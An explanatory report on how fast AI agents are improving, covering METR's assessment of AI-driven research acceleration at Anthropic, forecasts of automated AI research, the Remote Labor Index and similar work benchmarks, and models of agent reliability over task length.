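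There is now some evidence that AI does worse on real work than on the benchmark, even in software. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their staff gave to AI. The writer Ramez Naam uses these rates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend would have suggested tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

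The results are better for longer tasks at a lower success rate. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon on real research at that modest success rate must have roughly doubled in seven months or less.

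Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both findings can be true if agents' ability to finish long tasks some of the time is improving faster than their ability to finish short tasks every time. Some of the gain at OpenAI may also have come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

### How much does AI help the people who build it?

The next step in the argument is that AI speeds up AI research, which in its full form would be recursive self-improvement. AI companies clearly use a lot of AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic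 released days after filing to go public.

The resulting speedup in research is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as many lines of code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before.

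Such answers deserve little weight. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how badly calibrated people are when making such estimates. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Buck Shlegeris's organisation Redwood Research, argues that for even a fourfold gain, AI would have to be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. The post considers that very unlikely.

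Experiments should be able to settle this, but they have proved hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer trusts its data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people who probably gained most from AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

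METR has since tried comparing one AI model with another, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large difference between models released about four months apart, but it comes from a single task with a result that is very easy to measure. The pilot also doesn't show how either group compares with people who have no AI.

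OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, a gain of about two thirds per person. The gain would be smaller if the researchers imagined losing their least useful colleagues. The survey also posed a hypothetical choice, but the implied benefit is far below twelvefold.

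### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and coding tests are indirect evidence, since timelines depend on whether the models themselves improve faster. On 5 November 2026 METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first outside study of this question with access to a leading company's internal data. Its researchers worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

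METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report.

The best public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen.

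METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) more quickly. Anthropic's compute grows every year, but it was also growing in the slower period. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

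AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

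Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details would show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. As METR itself says, anyone outside the two organisations who believes the headline figure is, for now, relying largely on METR's judgement.

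### Has progress really doubled?

The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the test scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind and caught up, in which case some of its acceleration would be a one-off. METR also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected the result to be wrong, so he checked it against public data and became convinced it was right.

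The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, for a different reason. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, and such runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. Ord argues that without that jump, the scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview and noted that progress might slow again afterwards.

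Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but only for people who already trust METR, because outsiders can't assess that evidence themselves.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but better data, more staff and more computing power for experiments could all have contributed. The economists leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI.

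Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for taking extra precautions, which is met when two years of progress happen in one and AI is plausibly responsible for a large part of the gain. In August, Anthropic said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

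On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not give the forecasts behind the decision. According to the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model does not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company can therefore come near to doubling its pace while still needing its researchers.

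### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional American company automates its coding and then its research during 2027, and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The group's later forecasts come from a computer model that simulates many futures under different assumptions. By August 2026 those forecasts gave later dates than the scenario, but the group moved them earlier again because of METR's report.

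METR estimated that progress is now 1.9 times as fast in total, and guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the gain. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 0.9 gain is 0.72), which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers, will arrive.

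| Method | What it relies on | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how much research AI does keeps its trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the capability index adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
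| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 count | Median February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them depend on Anthropic's account of its own progress. The labour method uses the kind of self-reports that METR considers very weak, although it gives the latest date in the table. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can keep the loop going without more hardware, which many sceptics dispute.

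Filtering gives a sensible answer only if the AI Futures Model was right and the world took one of its rarer paths, because it keeps only the rare simulations that match METR's figure. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The model may instead have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong but have not settled on the reason. Their forecast becomes later than February when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because most simulations that reach 1.7 do so along a steeper path.

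METR's estimate could be the one that is wrong. If total progress were only 1.4 times as fast and AI still accounted for 80% of the gain, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. That is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected for this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and he expects superintelligence sooner. So much of the recent shift towards 2027 depends on choosing 1.9 over 1.4, and most of the evidence that would help decide between them is secret.

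### Would the loop keep going?

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is more impressive than it sounds, as Lifland and colleagues stress, because research also needs computing power to run experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computing power. A company with the same chips would then need the equivalent of 2.9 times as much labour to go 1.7 times as fast. The answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a gain in labour of only about two thirds, which would speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.3. Anthropic may get more out of its AI than OpenAI does, or one of the estimates may be badly off.

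Computing power might also limit further progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But trying ten ideas can take ten times as many experiments, and AI does not produce more chips as easily as it produces ideas. METR looked for limits in computing power, data and algorithmic progress and saw none that would block progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as it learned more.

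Even if nothing blocks progress outright, the loop could weaken. If the next big improvement in AI takes 12 months, each improvement doubles the speed of research, and each needs the same amount of research, the improvements take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and an endless series of them fits into two years. If each improvement instead makes research 1.5 times as fast but the following one needs twice as much research, they take 12, 16 and 21 months. Progress then slows down even though AI is still helping a great deal, since without it the improvements would have taken 12, 24 and 48 months.

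AI can speed up research substantially without setting off an explosion, which requires each improvement to increase the speed of research by more than it increases the difficulty of the next one. METR's estimate can't show whether this is happening, because one year of faster progress at one company is consistent with either possibility. METR did see hints that some of the growth rates had recently risen further, as they should early in a self-sustaining loop. A few more months of data from several companies would be far more informative, particularly if their spending grew steadily in the meantime.

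### From AI research to other jobs

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for SAR and TED-AI imply a good chance that, within months of replacing AI researchers, AI would be able to replace accountants, lawyers and managers. The reasoning is that a company with a SAR could set a huge number of tireless expert researchers to work on whatever its AI still does badly.

The main reason for doubt is that AI research suits AI unusually well. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade thousands of attempts, and it is easy to check whether code runs or training has become cheaper. Much of the clerk's work can't be graded this way. If she writes a tactless email to a supplier, the damage may show up months later as a late delivery, and nobody will trace it back to the email. A SAR would have to invent a way to learn from few examples and slow feedback, or get the data from employers who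 may not want to share it.

METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and Rodriguez notes that nobody knows whether AI has improved as quickly at messier work. Agents' skills are uneven even within AI research. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This unevenness makes it hard to assume that a system that excels at AI research will also handle supplier disputes.

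Test scores can also understate what AI can do. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not started improving much faster, even though AI has recently helped to solve famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Similarly, a model with only slightly better scores in office work could suddenly become useful for a whole job. The most direct way to find out is to give agents jobs that clients have paid people to do, and to judge the results as a client would.

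## How much paid work can AI agents complete today?

By 10 November 2026, the best AI agent could complete 41.3% of a fixed set of 240 freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were originally paid to do them. Just over a year earlier, the best agent completed 2.5%. Both figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which contains only projects that a person can finish alone from a written brief, so they do not show how much of all remote work AI can do.

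### Inside the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding incomplete or unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered.

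The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. Together they took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost almost $144,000. The average project took 28.9 hours, but the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200, so a few large projects pull up the average. One of the longer projects, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours.

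Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the test easier for AI. But the researchers also left out back-end software development, which involves code, something AI is unusually good at, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser. So the score doesn't necessarily overstate what AI could do across all remote work.

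An agent gets the brief and the files and works by itself. Three evaluators then judge whether the result satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. So evaluators now judge the work as a whole, which takes 11.4 minutes on average.

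At launch the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex. A score of 41% probably depends on many more borderline judgments than a score of 2.5% did.

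The standard may also be stricter than the market's. The freelancers chose which of their old projects to offer and presumably left out their worst. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first, so a typical professional might score well below 100%.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

The July scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

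| Agent | Scores as of | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
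| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

(Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.)

The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. This matches the table, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over a year. The score can double only once more, to about 83%, because the maximum is 100%.

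The share of projects that AI fails is a better guide to future progress. It fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, and at that rate it would halve about every 17 months. On that trend, the best agent would still fail about 30% of the projects in spring 2028. Which of the two trends proves more accurate will depend on whether the remaining projects are much harder than those AI already passes.

The latest jump also depends on a single model. Fable 5.1 passed only five more projects than Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 passed 56 more than Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points in either direction. That is far too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead, but it could easily explain the order of the four agents behind it.

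Some of the rise since launch comes from giving agents better conditions. The test's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists a maximum of $30 per project for the early agents, which at first had only an hour. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed each agent 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

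The models have improved a lot, and better test conditions don't seem to explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and more software than the first agents but scored only 3.75%. The three models tested in July had similar set-ups, yet Fable 5 passed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5. Still, the launch figure probably understated what AI could do at the time.

### What goes wrong, and what passes

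At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Many had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings, or images of a house that changed from one view to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when they have to look at it or listen to it. For example, an agent that can't compare two images of a house won't notice that the windows have moved between them.

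The few early successes were mostly in work that needs little checking of this kind. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites, and programmed interactive charts. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects are still those with many files that must fit together, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house.

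Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model is better at vision as well as coding and reasoning. Better vision would help with the kind of checking that earlier agents did badly, so it may account for part of the jump.

By July the failures had become harder to spot. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work, but the 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

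The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to pass about 3% of earlier models' work, as the human evaluators had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times as many as the humans did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An employer could use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether work is good enough to send to a customer.

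### Would a client save money?

Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if clients used AI wherever it succeeds at a lower price. Their calculation leaves out what clients would spend on failed attempts, which matters a lot when most attempts fail.

Suppose a client always tries AI first, spends the full $150 that Fable 5 was allowed in July, and hires a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. At a 41.3% success rate, this saves money on average only if the freelancer would charge more than about $363. More than half the projects in the test cost less than that. The true threshold could be lower, since agents don't always spend the full budget, or higher, since the client has to check the work. Evaluators need only 11 minutes to check a project, but they can compare it with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have.

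AI may also succeed most often on the cheapest projects. The six projects that Manus completed at launch were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, and their average value was less than half the overall average. If Fable 5.2's successes follow the same pattern, they account for less than 41.3% of the total value.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

The leading scores on two other tests of professional work were much higher early in 2026. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared all three tests for the research group Epoch AI.

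| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Usual output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Office documents | A written answer |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
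| Grading | People compare AI's work with a freelancer's | Experts compare AI's work with another expert's | AI checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

A GDPval task might be to prepare a quote for a customer as an account manager at a medical equipment company. The AI gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant international standards online and produces a new spreadsheet. Graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the expert's on 60% of tasks and saw no difference on 14%, which together make up its 74%.

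In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find the right material before it can do the task. One task is to work out the value of a company's payments to shareholders if it became a property investment trust. The company's documents are in a file system that also contains papers from unrelated companies and projects, and the AI has no web access. The benchmark's developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. Brand and Burnham don't know how far this made the tasks less typical of work in the professions.

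The same models did very differently on these tests. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting matched or beat the expert on 71% of GDPval tasks, yet at a medium setting it passed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The most obvious reason is that the tests require different types of output. Current AI developed largely from text, and Brand and Burnham note that the whole field is weaker at images, sound and video. A good analyst would also do badly at animating a pair of earbuds, but that wouldn't mean she couldn't do her own job.

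An agent's results also depend on its tools. Some early agents on the Remote Labor Index worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use weaker alternatives. Others had to rely on a separate video generator, and its mistakes, such as garbled lettering, ended up in their work. The benchmarks also have different pass marks. In GDPval, an AI only needs to produce work that one expert judges to be as good as another's, and Brand and Burnham could not tell what keeps graders from rewarding superficial polish.

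A newer and generally stronger model can do worse on a particular test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which gives models Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means losing about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol. It may have stopped working too early, which an employer could perhaps correct with better instructions.

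### Does AI fail more on longer tasks?

The tests above cover at most 44 occupations or 23 kinds of freelance work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study first released in April and revised in July, covers a much wider range of work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the O\*NET database, keeping those where they estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They had 41 models attempt realistic examples, and workers with experience of each task rated the answers more than 60,000 times.

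The workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the manager could use it without changes. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. In office and administrative support, which includes work like the accounts clerk's, 63.9% were usable without changes, compared with 49.8% in law.

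Success fell only slightly as tasks became longer. From the average of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep when they analysed METR's data in the same way. At that slope, a tenfold increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

The two slopes would affect workers differently. If the slope is steep, AI can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, AI gets somewhat better at everything at once, like a rising tide. Workers then have more warning but fewer safe tasks to move to.

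Mertens and colleagues think the large difference between the slopes has more to do with the kind of task than with METR's very short tasks or errors in workers' time estimates. METR's tasks have definite answers, so one mistake can ruin hours of work, while a long report can have a weak paragraph and still be usable. Removing METR's very short tasks barely changed the slope. Workers may have misjudged how long their tasks take, but their estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

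Their method may also have made long tasks easier. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words. A worker who takes a day to write a report may spend most of that day finding documents and asking colleagues for figures. If the prompt already contains these, the AI has to do only the last hour or two of the job.

However, the Remote Labor Index shows the same pattern with full projects and no such word limit. In July, the models succeeded at least as often on longer projects as on shorter ones, and perhaps slightly more often. AI could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can sometimes do quickly, but it finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Outside software, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed, so we can't use METR's time horizons to forecast when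 AI will be able to do a given office job.

A shallow slope can also make progress look faster than it is. When success hardly depends on task length, a small gain across all tasks greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a fixed success rate. In the study's data, that length doubled every 2.7 months for leading models, faster than METR's trend. Measured by failure rate, the same improvement looks slower, with a halving time of between 2.2 and 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates.

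For tasks of about an hour and a half, success rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates would reach 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Their newest models date from 2025, so the projection does not account for whatever caused the jumps on the Remote Labor Index in 2026.

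### Well-specified tasks and whole professions

Brand and Burnham's main criticism, which applies to all of these tests, is that someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files. The AI then makes one attempt, without asking questions, getting feedback or having to take a company's policies and plans into account. They conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI had automated a profession. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

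A test task based on one of the accounts clerk's month-end reconciliations would leave out much of her work. It could supply the ledger, the bank statement and a note explaining the odd payment to a supplier in March. But she had to find out about that payment herself, and knowing whom to ring was most of the work.

When Brand and Burnham wrote this in February, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, and they thought it reasonable to expect AI to take longer to master that test than the other two. Nine months later the top score was ten times as high, so failure at nearly all freelance projects is no longer a reason to dismiss AI workers. The criticism still stands, because the same 240 projects still lack conversations and colleagues. But AI has improved so quickly at well-specified work that it would be rash to assume it will stay bad at other work for long.

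### What would 50% or 90% mean?

Fable 5.2 would need to pass 21 more projects to reach 50%. The effect on freelancers would depend on which projects those were. If AI passed nearly all the audio and logo projects but failed nearly all the architectural ones, it could compete with sound editors for almost all their work, while architects would notice little. If it instead passed half the projects in every field, clients in every field would have to check whether each result was acceptable. Distinguishing these cases would require results by category and price.

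If AI scored 90%, trying it first for $150 would save money on average for any project costing more than about $167, which includes most of the projects in the test. Clients would still have to catch the one result in ten that isn't good enough, which can be difficult, as the bathroom picture shows. But a score that high would be strong evidence that AI can do the whole job of many freelancers who make their living from short commissions with clear briefs.

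It would not show that clients had stopped hiring freelancers. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork from 10 November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Some freelancers could lose their current work and find other work on the same platform.

Even a result of 90% would be weak evidence that agents could replace employees. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the new model "almost" AGI, meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he adds that most jobs also involve many other tasks. A test of the clerk's job would have to put an agent in charge of a real company's invoices for several months, with suppliers who answer late and exceptions that nobody has written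 down.

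## What can a human employee do that AI agents still cannot?

An accounts clerk in her first week is slow and asks a lot of questions. A year later she knows which supplier tends to send the same invoice twice, which manager forgets to approve payments, and where she is likely to make mistakes. Most tests of AI agents compare them with people like the clerk in her first week. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

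AI agents fall short of an experienced clerk in several ways, some of which researchers have measured much better than others. They have measured reliability, though there is a lively dispute about what the results mean. They have little data on how well agents learn over months, so discussion of that shortcoming rests mostly on argument.

### How reliable is an agent with a 16-hour horizon?

METR's best-known figures are for tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate too low for most employers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that we can learn nothing about reliable performance from such figures. METR also reports figures for 80% success, but not for 99%. Measuring 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

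We can still estimate what a 50% horizon implies. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive material. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

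2^(−t/H)

An AI agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 5 hours (16 × log₂(1/0.8)). Its success rate reaches 99% only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, an AI's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon would be at least five hours. The measured figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam's figure of about four hours is also below that. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

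METR's own curve matches both points for Mythos Preview if β, which sets how steeply success falls with task length, is about 0.84. The table compares the two curves.

| Success rate | Task length if risk is constant | Task length on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 29 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |

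The last few rows are extrapolations, and the 99% row is close to a guess. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses another curve that fits METR's data almost as well but gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

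### Why the simple model misses

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. Suppose half of them are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 125 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4.5 hours. The agent completes about 92% of the easy 16-hour tasks and 8% of the hard ones, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. But its average success rate falls to 80% at just over three hours, because it often fails even short hard tasks. The combined curve looks much like the one for Mythos Preview, even though the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task.

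Ord now prefers the explanation that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. An agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools may already be past the part where it was most likely to fail. He changed his mind because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who found a constant risk implausible and fitted a curve that allows the risk to change. For every model, the best fit was a falling risk. The fitted risk fell even faster for people, so they would do better than AI on very long tasks if both had the same 50% horizon.

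*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve could come entirely from tasks with constant but different risks, as in the example above. It could even come from tasks in which the risk rises.

If an agent repeats a set of tasks and always succeeds at some and always fails at others, its risk of failure differs between tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao finds no sign in these data that the risk falls as an agent works through a task. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, it seems to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. This result depends on assumptions that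 can't be verified from the data, and it comes from a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

The dispute matters to employers. If an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, an employer can identify those tasks and give it only the others, on which it will be far more reliable than it is on average. But choosing tasks carefully won't help if every long task carries the same risk.

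### Checking and trying again

An unreliable agent can still do reliable work if someone notices its failures. Suppose it completes a task half the time and each attempt is independent. With perfect checking, three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and seven give 99%.

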